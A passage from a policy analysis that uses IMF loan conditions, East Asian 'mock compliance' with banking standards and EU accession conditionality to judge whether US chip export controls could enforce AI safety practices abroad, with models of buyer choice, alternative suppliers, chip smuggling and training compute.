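The 2003 programmes in Colombia and Ecuador show why it is hard to settle whether outside pressure helps reformers. Both governments faced parliaments that opposed key measures, but Colombia made good progress while Ecuador passed very little of the legislation it had promised. The pressure may have helped Colombia's reformers, but it did not help Ecuador's enough. Officials from both countries told the evaluators that some conditions could even strengthen the opposition, especially if they required new laws.

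Ownership is also hard to measure in advance. Observers often conclude that a government was committed to a reform because it carried the reform out, then cite that commitment as the reason it did so. The selection problem in the nuclear cases also arises here, since the IMF may demand the deepest reforms from the least willing governments.

The best evidence against the lever theory is that governments that met their loan conditions were no more likely to continue reforming than those that missed them. If conditions often decided whether governments reformed, meeting them should have led to more reform. The evaluators' test was too crude to detect occasional successes, but its results make frequent success unlikely.

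Some reformers proposed that the IMF specify results and let governments choose how to reach them, which in principle leaves governments more control. The IMF allows both this type of condition and conditions that require specific actions. BIS could likewise require a developer to keep a dangerous capability out of public hands and let the developer choose the method. Someone would still have to judge whether the developer had succeeded.

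### Bank rules in East Asia after 1997

In July 1997 a financial crisis began in Thailand and soon spread across East Asia. The IMF lent to Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea. Officials in rich countries largely blamed lax bank supervision and loans to well-connected companies, so the IMF's conditions included better financial regulation.

The G7, a group of rich countries, also asked specialised bodies to write international standards for banking, accounting, corporate governance and public data. The IMF and the World Bank promoted them. The standards were voluntary, but governments that needed foreign money came under heavy pressure to adopt them.

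One of the most important was a minimum ratio of 8 percent between a bank's capital and its loans, with riskier loans counting for more. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose money. A bank with $10 million in capital and $100 million in loans, all counted in full, has a ratio of 10 percent.

If borrowers fail to repay $6 million and the bank admits it, its capital falls to $4 million and its ratio to about 4 percent. The regulator should then make it raise more money or close. But if the regulator lets the bank treat the bad loans as healthy, the bank can keep reporting a ratio of 10 percent.

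*When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter, 2004) compared banks' reported ratios with ratings by Moody's, a credit rating agency. The ratings measured how strong the banks would be without government help, from A (strongest) to E (weakest).

| Country | Average reported capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's average rating, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
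| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |

Judging by the ratios, Indonesia's banks were much safer than American ones. Moody's gave them its lowest rating.

Thailand's rules show how banks could report such figures. From April 2000, some bad loans counted as healthy as soon as the bank and the borrower agreed on new terms. Banks could also deduct the value of collateral from the losses they had to record on a bad loan, even though the collateral was often overvalued and hard to seize through the courts.

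DBS, a Singaporean bank, had to report how a Thai bank it owned would look under Singapore's rules. The Thai bank's bad loans would have been about five times higher, and it would have been technically insolvent, although it had positive net assets under Thai accounting.

Walter (2008), in *Governing finance*, calls this pattern "mock compliance". Governments adopted the standards, but regulators and banks did not follow them. This can suit everyone involved, since the government satisfies its lenders, the banks stay open, and outsiders cannot easily detect it.

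### Indonesia and South Korea

Both countries adopted international standards under pressure, but South Korea was more open about how well it was meeting them. By February 2004 it had published nine assessments of its financial system and policies, including one of its bank supervision, while Indonesia had published none. In November 1999 South Korea also became the first Asian country the IMF certified as meeting its standard for publishing economic data. Indonesia followed in June 2000.

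Walter counts South Korea among the countries with mock compliance, together with Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, but found a smaller gap between rules and practice there than in the other three. To help banks rebuild their profits, the South Korean authorities let them expand rapidly into consumer lending, especially through credit cards. The boom collapsed and left the banks with new bad loans.

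Politics may explain some of the difference. South Koreans elected Kim Dae-jung, a critic of the country's conglomerates, as president two weeks after the IMF approved its loan in December 1997. Indonesia's President Suharto, whose family and friends owned many of the businesses that reform threatened, resigned in May 1998 amid riots.

Walter gives more weight to cost. Strict rules would have forced many banks to close or take public money, and these outcomes were most expensive where the crisis had been deepest. Family ownership of companies made reform even harder, because owners did not want to disclose who controlled what or whom they lent to.

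Singapore suffered much less from the crisis and set its minimum capital ratio at 12 percent, well above the international minimum of 8 percent. Its regulator was not politically independent, so independence cannot explain the high ratio. Singapore had not published any assessments by February 2004, which shows that a country can comply without being open about it.

On this account, a country's willingness to carry out loan conditions depends partly on what it can afford. A developer with plenty of money could delay a model for a month after a bad test result, but one about to run out of money would have a strong reason to publish the same safety framework and release the model anyway.

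Walter also identifies four points at which a standard can fail: parliament may reject the law, ministers may choose not to enforce it, officials may lack the skill or honesty to apply it, and companies may evade it. A safety condition that relied on foreign law could fail at any of these points, and outsiders could easily observe only the first.

### What outsiders could count

Walter argues that compliance depends on how burdensome a standard is for those who must follow it and how hard it is for outsiders to check. Governments have the most reason to pretend to comply when a standard is both burdensome and hard to check.

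A comparison of two standards fits this theory. The IMF's data standard requires governments to publish economic figures on time, which places little burden on companies, and the IMF lists on a website which countries meet it. International accounting standards, by contrast, can force companies to reveal losses, and even experts struggle to tell how closely a country follows them. Of 18 countries that had suffered major banking crises in the previous decade, 14 met the data standard by the end of 2003, but only one had adopted international or US accounting rules.

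The results don't show which cause mattered more, because the data standard was both easier to meet and easier to check. Meeting the standard did not protect a country from crisis. Thailand had started posting data under it in September 1996, ten months before its crisis. The IMF also could not check whether a government reported its figures honestly.

The capital ratio was a particular problem because it looked easy to check. Outsiders could compare it with 8 percent, but the ratio depended on officials' judgement about which loans were bad and how much land was worth. Similarly, a report that an AI model completed 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

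The IMF and the World Bank sent experts to assess how well countries followed the standards, which could have exposed some of the pretence. But governments could refuse an assessment or keep it private, and published versions could leave out information that might upset markets. The assessors also had reasons to be lenient. Walter notes that saying openly that a country's banks were short of capital could have started a bank run and damaged relations with its government. Private analysts told US auditors that the published reports were out of date and too dense to be useful.

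## Did EU candidates keep the rules they adopted in order to join?

The European Union (EU) asks much more of candidate countries than the IMF asks of borrowers, but it can offer them permanent membership rather than a few years of loans. Eight post-communist countries joined in 2004 after adopting more than 80,000 pages of EU law. They have now been members for 22 years, so researchers can see which rules they kept after joining.

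### How a country joins

A candidate must be a stable democracy with a working market economy, respect the rule of law and protect minorities. It must also adopt all existing EU law, which officials call the acquis. The acquis covers subjects as varied as food labels and power station emissions, and now includes rules for AI developers.

Negotiators divide the acquis into chapters, currently 35, on subjects such as public procurement. The candidate cannot change the rules, so the talks are mostly about how soon it will apply them. The EU sets benchmarks, specific steps the candidate must take before a chapter can open or close. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports on each candidate every year. Every member government must approve each stage and ratify the final treaty, so any one can block a candidate for reasons of its own.

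The EU made the process stricter after the eastern enlargement. It now opens the chapters on courts, basic rights and policing first and closes them last, which gives the Commission years to check whether a candidate applies its new laws.

Members trade freely with one another, receive EU subsidies and vote on EU law. For a poor country next to a rich market, membership is a much larger reward than an IMF loan or a shipment of chips.

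### The external incentives model

In *Governance by Conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) used an external incentives model that treats accession as a bargain. A government weighs the reward against the burden of adopting the rules, and the EU withholds the reward if the government does not comply. They found that this model explained the spread of EU rules in eastern Europe better than other theories, such as the theory that the EU had persuaded candidates its rules were right.

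They made the argument in words, but it can be reduced to a short formula. A government complies if

(p − q) × R > C

R is what membership is worth to the government, and C is the cost of adopting the rules. The chance of getting in is p if the government complies and q if it does not. A credible promise means a high p, and a credible threat means a low q.

Suppose membership is worth 100 to a government and the rules cost it 30. If its chance of joining is 90% when it complies and 10% when it doesn't, complying adds 80 to the expected value of membership, which is more than the rules cost, so it complies. If voters in existing member states turn against enlargement and the 90% chance falls to 35%, complying adds only 25, so the government stops, even though membership is worth as much as before.

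Timing affects R, because membership in ten years is worth little to ministers who face an election in two. Vague conditions cause delay or lead governments to take the wrong measures. C is highest when a rule threatens a government's hold on power or hurts groups that can block its adoption. C can be low when ministers already want a reform and use the EU's demand to overcome opposition, as some finance ministers did with the IMF's demands.

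Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, reviewed how the model had held up in four settings, and reached the same main conclusion in the version they published in 2020:

| Setting | Incentive | Credibility | Domestic cost | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe before joining | Very large | High | Mixed | Good |
| Eastern Europe after joining, market rules | Small | High | Low | Good |
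| Eastern Europe after joining, democracy | Large on paper | Low, because the threat is weak | High | Poor |
| Western Balkans and Turkey | Very large | Low, because the promise is weak | High | Poor |

Credibility explained most of the variation. The second row is puzzling, though, because a country that has joined stays a member whether or not it complies, so p and q are equal and the left side of the formula is zero. The EU can still impose penalties, but they are far smaller than the loss of membership. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had therefore expected compliance to weaken after 2004.

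### Market rules after 2004

Compliance with most EU law did not weaken after the candidates joined. Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, found that in their first four years of membership, nearly all the new members complied better than nearly all the old ones.

The evidence came from infringement cases. Much EU law takes the form of directives, which each country must transpose, or write into its own law, by a deadline. If a country is late or gets it wrong, the Commission sends a formal warning called a reasoned opinion. It can then take the country to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In *Compliance after Conditionality*, Sedelmeier (2016) counted these warnings and court referrals from 2005 to 2010. The Czech Republic and Poland did worse than the other new members but better than the old members' average. Poland later became one of the worst performers in the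 EU.

Sedelmeier traced the good compliance record to two effects of the accession process. Candidates had set up special offices to push thousands of EU rules through weak bureaucracies, and many kept the offices after joining. Governments had also learned from years of reports and rankings to see compliance as the mark of a good member, at least where they liked the EU. A developer that hired an evaluation team to get chips might likewise keep using it because the team was already there.

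Being a new member does not by itself explain the result. Börzel and Sedelmeier found that new members complied better than old ones in three of the EU's four rounds of enlargement, but the southern countries that joined in the 1980s did worse. The eastern countries had faced much tougher conditions before joining.

Toshkov (2008) followed 119 directives in eight candidate countries and found that, even before 2004, they adopted trade rules on time but environmental rules late. Political preferences and government capacity both affected the timing.

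### Dead letters

Infringement cases mainly measure what governments write into law. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2007) looked at what happened in workplaces. In 2005 and 2006 Falkner and Treib's team interviewed officials and held group discussions with people affected by three EU labour directives in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. One directive limited working time, and the other two banned discrimination at work.

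The laws the four new members passed complied better than the older members' had. All four put the working time directive into national law on time and essentially correctly. Slovenia, for example, cut its maximum working week from 50 hours to 48. Hungary and Slovenia passed anti-discrimination laws that went well beyond what the EU required. The Czech government failed to get a full anti-discrimination act through parliament, but it was still trying in 2006, two years after the country joined.

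In practice, the laws were mostly "dead letters". Many employees worked longer than the legal limit because they needed the money, and hospital staff on call worked far beyond it. Employers avoided hiring young women who might become pregnant. Gay workers often hid their sexuality for fear of discrimination.

Falkner and Treib blamed the enforcement systems. Few workers knew their rights, and those who did were afraid of losing their jobs if they complained. Unions were too weak to help, representing only 17 percent of employees in Hungary, compared with about 80 percent in Denmark and Sweden. New equality bodies lacked money and staff. A first court ruling could take three years in the Czech Republic. Labour inspectors concentrated on accidents and undeclared work, and often had technical training that did not cover discrimination. In Slovakia and Slovenia, they were also said to be too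 friendly with employers.

Many of these problems began before membership, so the four countries had failed to apply the rules properly from the start rather than abandoned them after joining. Walter found much the same pattern, mock compliance, in Asian banking.

### How both findings can be true

A ministry and a parliament can transpose a directive in a few months. Applying it takes inspectors, judges, and workers willing to complain. Commission officials can read a new law in Brussels but rarely see what happens on a Slovak building site. If nobody there complains, a country can have a clean infringement record even though nobody obeys the law.

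Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, tested this with reports that the Commission had ordered from outside experts. The reports covered national laws under 65 directives and actual practice under 24 of them. Eastern members transposed directives into national law faster than western ones. Compliance in practice did not differ significantly between the two groups, except in social policy, the field that Falkner and Treib had studied.

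In social policy, western members' odds of applying a rule correctly were nearly twice those of eastern members. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how effective each government's administration was, which suggests that the obstacle was administrative capacity. The evidence outside social policy is thin, because 14 of the 24 directives concerned justice and home affairs and only three concerned the environment.

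Falkner and Treib put Ireland and Italy, both long-standing members, in the same group as the four new eastern members, where rules were adopted but often not enforced.

### Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania joined in January 2007, although the Commission had warned months earlier that neither had done enough about corruption or its courts. The EU admitted them with an extra set of conditions, the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, which set six benchmarks for Bulgaria and four for Romania. The Commission reported regularly on their progress.

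These reports had little force. EU law said very little about how a member should prosecute corrupt ministers, so the Commission could not take a country to court for missing a benchmark, as it could for implementing a directive late. But in 2008 it permanently withdrew €220 million of EU money from Bulgaria because of fraud and mismanagement. Other governments also kept both countries out of the Schengen passport-free zone for more than a decade, partly because of corruption.

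Romania made more progress than Bulgaria, which convicted few senior officials. Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions against many senior politicians, including a former prime minister. In January 2017 the Romanian government issued an emergency decree decriminalising some kinds of official misconduct, but withdrew it within days after the country's largest protests since 1989. A year later it removed the chief anti-corruption prosecutor. The Commission closed the mechanism for both countries in 2023, after 16 years.

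The difference between the two countries is hard to attribute to Brussels, which monitored both in much the same way. Romania had prosecutors who were willing to use their powers and a public that defended them.

EU pressure did work in Romania in 2012, when the government broke constitutional rules to try to remove an unpopular president and then mostly gave in to the EU's demands. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that the president was unlikely to win another election, so the government could back down without risking its own power.

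### Hungary and Poland

Hungary and Poland had been among the strongest candidates. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary rewrote the constitution and weakened the courts and media that might have checked it. Poland's Law and Justice party began to take control of the courts in 2015.

The EU's strongest sanction, under Article 7 of its treaty, can suspend a member's voting rights. But all the other members must first agree that the country has seriously and persistently broken the EU's values, so Hungary and Poland could each block a finding against the other. The ordinary infringement procedure was easier to use but could address only part of the problem. Hungary lowered judges' retirement age, forcing many out early, and the Court of Justice ruled that this was age discrimination. Hungary changed the law, but it compensated most of these judges instead of reinstating them.

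The EU then began withholding money, which did not require unanimity. In December 2022 its governments froze €6.3 billion of EU funds for Hungary over corruption risks. The Commission also held back both countries' shares of the EU's pandemic recovery fund until they met conditions on their courts.

Both governments made partial changes. Poland abolished a disciplinary chamber for judges, for which the Court of Justice had been fining it €1 million a day, and set up another chamber to do similar work. Hungary passed a law to strengthen judicial independence, and in December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion of other funds it had been withholding. The release came the day before a summit at which Orbán had threatened to veto decisions on Ukraine, and the European Parliament took the Commission to court over it. If governments believe they can get the money by threatening a veto,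 q rises and they have less reason to comply.

In both countries, full access to the money came only after voters had replaced the government. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023, and in February 2024 the Commission opened access to up to €137 billion, based largely on a reform plan, before Poland had passed the main laws. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, then referred a key bill on judicial appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it.

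Péter Magyar's party won Hungary's election in April 2026, and Magyar agreed terms with the Commission in May. On 31 August, the recovery fund's deadline, the government announced that it had met every condition and had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation in the process, according to Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026).

In October EU governments ended the 2022 funding curbs and released €4.2 billion, as Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reported. Hungary had lost the rest of the €6.3 billion because it ran out of time to use it. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the €10 billion recovery payment, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026). Sources expected the penalty for the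 unmet condition to be minimal.

Nobody yet knows whether Hungary will apply the new laws. Three members of the European Parliament visited Budapest in the autumn and found that the reforms largely met the conditions. But one of them, Freund (2026), cautions in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* that it remains to be seen how far the changes reach everyday practice. Hungary has also moved to join the EU's public prosecutor's office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (2026). Orbán had refused to join. The Commission's assessment was a one-off, but the prosecutor's office can keep investigating the misuse of EU money after the EU has paid it out.

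The frozen money may have helped the opposition in both elections by showing voters concretely what the government's conduct cost. But Orbán held out for more than three years at great expense, and the deepest changes came from a successor who wanted them.

### The Western Balkans

The EU promised membership to the Western Balkan countries in 2003, but only Croatia has joined. Noutcheva (2009), in *Fake, partial and imposed compliance*, examined three cases in which the EU made demands about the structure of the state.

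In 2002 the EU pressed Serbia and Montenegro to stay together as one country because it feared another break-up would restart the region's wars. The two republics set up joint institutions but never made them work, which Noutcheva calls fake compliance. Only Montenegro used the euro. A common customs tariff would have raised prices for Montenegrin shoppers, and the EU dropped its demand for one. In 2006 about 55 percent of Montenegrin voters chose independence, and the union ended.

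Bosnia complied in part. The EU wanted one national police structure, but Bosnian Serb leaders saw it as a threat to their self-governing territory. After years of deadlock, the parties agreed on a much weaker version in November 2007. The EU accepted it and within days initialled the agreement Bosnia wanted. In the third case, Serbia refused to accept Kosovo's independence, and most EU countries recognised Kosovo anyway.

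Noutcheva argues that the burden of complying does not fully explain these results, since parties that favoured reform and EU membership also resisted. These parties did not accept that the EU had a right to make such demands, and suspected it of acting for its own security. A foreign government could make the same objection to a US safety condition if it thought Washington was protecting its own AI companies.

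The EU did better when its demands were narrower and the reward was closer. It refused to open membership talks with Croatia until Croatia helped in the hunt for Ante Gotovina, a general wanted for war crimes, and Croatia cooperated. In 2010, as the talks neared their end, Croatia sought the arrest of its former prime minister, Ivo Sanader, for corruption. Serbia entered a dialogue with Kosovo in 2011, when the EU made clear that it would otherwise block Serbia's path to membership. Soon afterwards, the Commission recommended Serbia for candidate status.

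Macedonia's reforms slowed after the EU broke its promise. The country became a candidate in 2005 and quickly passed EU-inspired laws, but from 2009 Greece blocked its negotiations because of a dispute over the country's name. A wiretapping scandal in 2015 revealed how far the ruling party had captured the state. In 2019 the country changed its name to North Macedonia, but France then blocked the talks, and Bulgaria did so the following year.

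The EU spent about €700 million on the rule of law in the Western Balkans between 2014 and 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU support for Rule of law has little impact on fundamental reforms*. The European Court of Auditors' *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans* (2022) found that the money had helped with technical matters, such as making courts more efficient, but had done little for fundamental reform. The auditors partly blamed a lack of political will and recommended that the Commission use conditions more.

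### Ukraine in July 2025

Ukraine created its National Anti-Corruption Bureau after the 2014 revolution, in large part because of outside pressure. The IMF wanted such an agency, and the EU made anti-corruption reform a condition of visa-free travel. A specialised prosecutor's office takes the bureau's cases to court. Since 2019 a separate High Anti-Corruption Court, another IMF condition, has tried them.

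Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 gave the EU strategic reasons to admit Ukraine. Four months later, the EU granted Ukraine candidate status, a speed that Minesashvili's *Europeanization in Times of War* calls unprecedented. The EU's strategic interest raised p, but it could also have raised q if Ukrainian leaders concluded that the EU needed Ukraine too much to insist on its conditions.

On 22 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that put both agencies under the prosecutor general, a political appointee, who could now take over their cases or close them. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it the same day. Security officers had searched the homes of bureau staff the day before, alleging Russian infiltration.

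Crowds gathered in Kyiv and other cities that evening in the first large protests against the government since the invasion. EU leaders demanded explanations, and the commissioner for enlargement called the law a serious step back. The Commission announced that it would hold back about €1.5 billion because Ukraine had missed earlier reform deadlines, including one for appointing judges to the anti-corruption court. On 31 July parliament voted 331 to 0 to restore the agencies' independence, and Zelensky signed the new law the same day.

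The protests and the foreign pressure came at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered more. Ukraine depended on European money to pay its civil servants during the war and was still waiting to join the EU, whereas Hungary had already joined when Orbán began to weaken its courts. But funders had complained about earlier backsliding in Ukraine without getting a reversal in nine days.

The agencies then used their independence. In November 2025 they exposed an alleged kickback scheme worth about $100 million at the state nuclear power company, involving a former business partner of Zelensky. Two ministers lost their jobs, and the president's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home. This is strong evidence of implementation, because the investigations hurt the people who had signed the law restoring the agencies' powers.

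The conditions had created institutions that had their own staff, a public record, and supporters who would protest for them. Few people would protest if an AI company quietly stopped evaluating its models.

### Capacity or will

In labour law, the main obstacle was administrative capacity. Zhelyazkova and colleagues also found that political support affected whether the rules were applied in countries with middling administrations. The weakest administrations did not apply the rules even under a supportive prime minister, while the strongest applied them whatever the prime minister thought.

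On courts and corruption, the evidence suggests that compliance depended on political will. Hungary's civil service had adopted the whole acquis before 2004, and in 2026 it pushed through more than 100 measures in about four months once ministers wanted them. Passing laws is easier than implementing them, but a lack of state capacity does not explain why the previous government had not passed these measures.

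The trends in the Western Balkans and Turkey fit this view. According to indicators that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier collected, governments there became steadily more effective after 2003, while democracy improved only until about 2009 and declined after 2013. A shortage of capable officials is unlikely to explain that pattern. Noutcheva and Aydın-Düzgit (2012), in *Lost in Europeanisation*, studied judicial reform in Croatia, Albania and Turkey. They concluded that a credible prospect of membership and a capable state were both necessary but not sufficient, because the results also depended on whether reform suited the ruling elite.

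A lack of capacity and a lack of willingness call for different remedies. If a Malaysian regulator lacked staff who could judge an incident report from an AI developer, Washington could pay to train some. Training would achieve little if ministers wanted to protect a national champion from embarrassment. But the EU could not always separate the two problems. Börzel argues that weak institutions and ethnic conflict in the Western Balkans reduced both the capacity and the willingness to comply. In Bosnia, the leaders who would have had to build a stronger central state stood to lose power to it.

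## Is the supply of chips strong enough leverage?

A candidate for EU membership that disliked the terms had no close substitute, but a buyer of chips may have other suppliers. The buyer may also be able to take the chips and ignore the condition, and how tempting that is depends partly on how good the other suppliers are.

### A model of the buyer's choice

The numbers in this model are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A buyer values access to US chips at B and its next-best supply at A. Carrying out the safety practices would cost it C, and adopting them only on paper would cost c, which is much less. If the buyer complies only on paper, the supplier detects this with probability d and then cuts off access with probability s, which leaves the buyer with A.

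The buyer has three options:

- carry out the practices, which is worth B − C
- adopt them on paper, which is worth B − c − d × s × (B − A)
- refuse, which is worth A

Real compliance therefore beats nominal compliance only if

d × s × (B − A) > C − c

The left side is the loss the buyer expects from pretending, and the right side is what pretending saves. If B = 100, C = 20 and c = 2, pretending saves 18.

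| d | s | A | Expected loss from pretending | Worth of real compliance | Worth of nominal compliance | Worth of refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 30 | 14 | 80 | 84 | 30 | Nominal |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 30 | 22.4 | 80 | 75.6 | 30 | Real |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 85 | 4.8 | 80 | 93.2 | 85 | Nominal |

In the second row, better detection leads the buyer to stop pretending. In the third, the supplier is just as watchful and strict, but the buyer pretends again because it would now lose only 15 if its access were cut off.

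The buyer still doesn't refuse. With d at 0.8 and s at 0.4, it actually complies until A reaches about 44, pretends to comply from there up to about 97, and refuses only above that. A decent alternative weakens the threat of losing US chips. But the buyer gives up almost nothing by signing, so it refuses only when the alternative is nearly as good as US chips. A supplier that sees every buyer sign could easily think its leverage is strong when it has already lost most of it.

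Like the external incentives model of EU accession, this model leaves out buyers that want to adopt the practice anyway, for whom C is small or negative. It also overstates the supplier's leverage, because BIS cannot easily recover installed chips. B is therefore only the value of the chips the buyer still hopes to receive, which falls as the data centre fills.

### Other suppliers

AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they are US companies, so their customers would still be subject to US controls. The main supplier that could free a customer from those controls is Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

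*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, because export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the densest chips and Chinese substitutes probably won't arrive before then.

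Few of Huawei's Ascend chips seem to leave China. The research group Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of them to Chinese customers in its estimate because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44 percent to 678,000 over the same period.

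Counting chips makes Huawei look stronger than it is, since its chips are slower. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Chinese chip designers together passed half of their home market by July, but Nvidia still led in training frontier models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

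A is therefore low at the moment for a buyer outside China that wants a large training cluster, but it is higher for small orders. An Ascend 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as an H200, so 2,000 Ascends could roughly replace the 1,000 H200s that the Malaysian company wants. The company would have to adapt its software. Huawei would have to spare the chips, but 2,000 is little more than a thousandth of its output this year. Beijing could supply them as a political favour to one government even while Huawei was unable to serve the world market.

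### Renting instead of buying

A developer does not need to own chips, because several of the companies that hold the most AI computing power rent it out. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

A start-up that disliked the safety clause in a Malaysian operator's rental contract could rent from a nearby US cloud company, which may not need a licence for its chips. The start-up would lose little by switching. A condition attached only to licences would therefore mostly push developers from licensed operators to US clouds, and the Malaysian operator would have a good reason not to enforce it, because enforcing it would drive customers away.

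A safety clause in the contracts of the big US clouds would reach far more developers than a condition on chip sales. It would also be easier to enforce, because a cloud provider can suspend an account the same day, whereas a chip supplier can only refuse the next order.

Chinese companies have made extensive use of rented chips. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for large rentals of this kind.

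### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that there was evidence of chip smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres. Huang testified that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's inspectors see inside some boxes.

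Megaspeed reportedly kept getting Nvidia chips from other companies. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire complains that the hearings did not establish the most important fact, how many chips reached China. Nvidia's own audit of Megaspeed in late 2025 found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

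Estimates of the total rest on different kinds of evidence, and all of them are large:

- Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they use.
- Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.
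- Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

The customs gap is suggestive but could have other causes, since two countries' records of the same trade rarely match. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) supports the general picture, using Chinese government records and company data to trace likely routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

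Smuggling gives Chinese developers a much better alternative than they would have with Huawei's output alone. It does less for a Malaysian developer, who can get chips legally by accepting the condition. But smuggling also attracts buyers on whom a safety condition has no effect. A company that plans to resell its chips in China will sign any promise about evaluations, because it never intends to train a model.

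The smuggling cases also suggest that d is well below 0.8. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country that has only a few hundred megawatts. If such a conspicuous order got through, a skipped evaluation would be easy to miss.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 per chip. At that price the Malaysian order is worth about $34 million, so the wages of a few evaluators would be small by comparison, and a consultant's fee for drafting a framework would be negligible. The largest part of C is the money lost when a bad test result delays or stops a release, and a buyer can avoid that loss by pretending to comply.

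The developer bears that cost, but the operator is the one that wants the chips. Their alternatives differ too:

| Buyer | Next-best supply in late 2026 | How close it comes to buying US chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf company building a very large data centre | Little, since Huawei could not fill the order | Far |
| Malaysian operator wanting 1,000 chips | Possibly Huawei, with Beijing's help | Some way off, but closing |
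| Start-up renting 200 chips | A US cloud company nearby | Almost equal |
| Chinese frontier developer | Huawei, smuggled chips and whatever it can still rent | Some way off |

The UAE's leading AI company has the most to lose and should be the easiest to influence, but the United States has already given it access to chips without a licence.

### How much computing power a capable model needs

All this assumes that good models need a great many chips, which a disclosure from Anthropic puts in some doubt. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been higher.

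About 13,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full theoretical speed. Training falls well short of that speed, so a developer might need 40,000, still less than a third of what Megaspeed imported.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since developers outside the monitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than planned. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" of its models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. That is plausible, so a developer that wants to match the best models may still need a cluster that is hard to assemble without US approval.

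Algorithms also keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that developers need about a sixth as much computing power each year as the year before to reach the same level of ability. If that continues, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The Malaysian company's 1,000 H200s, running at full speed, would need more than three years for 10²⁶ operations and about a month for 2.8 × 10²⁴.

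The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that developers who are catching up improve their algorithmic efficiency 60-fold a year. One commenter objected that the figure depends on models such as Grok 3, whose makers used huge amounts of computing to make up for poor algorithms, so almost any successor would look efficient. The sixfold estimate seems safer for planning.

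Leverage may erode more slowly than this arithmetic implies. Leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so a developer with few chips gains less from the same idea. Companies also run many experiments for each model they release, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

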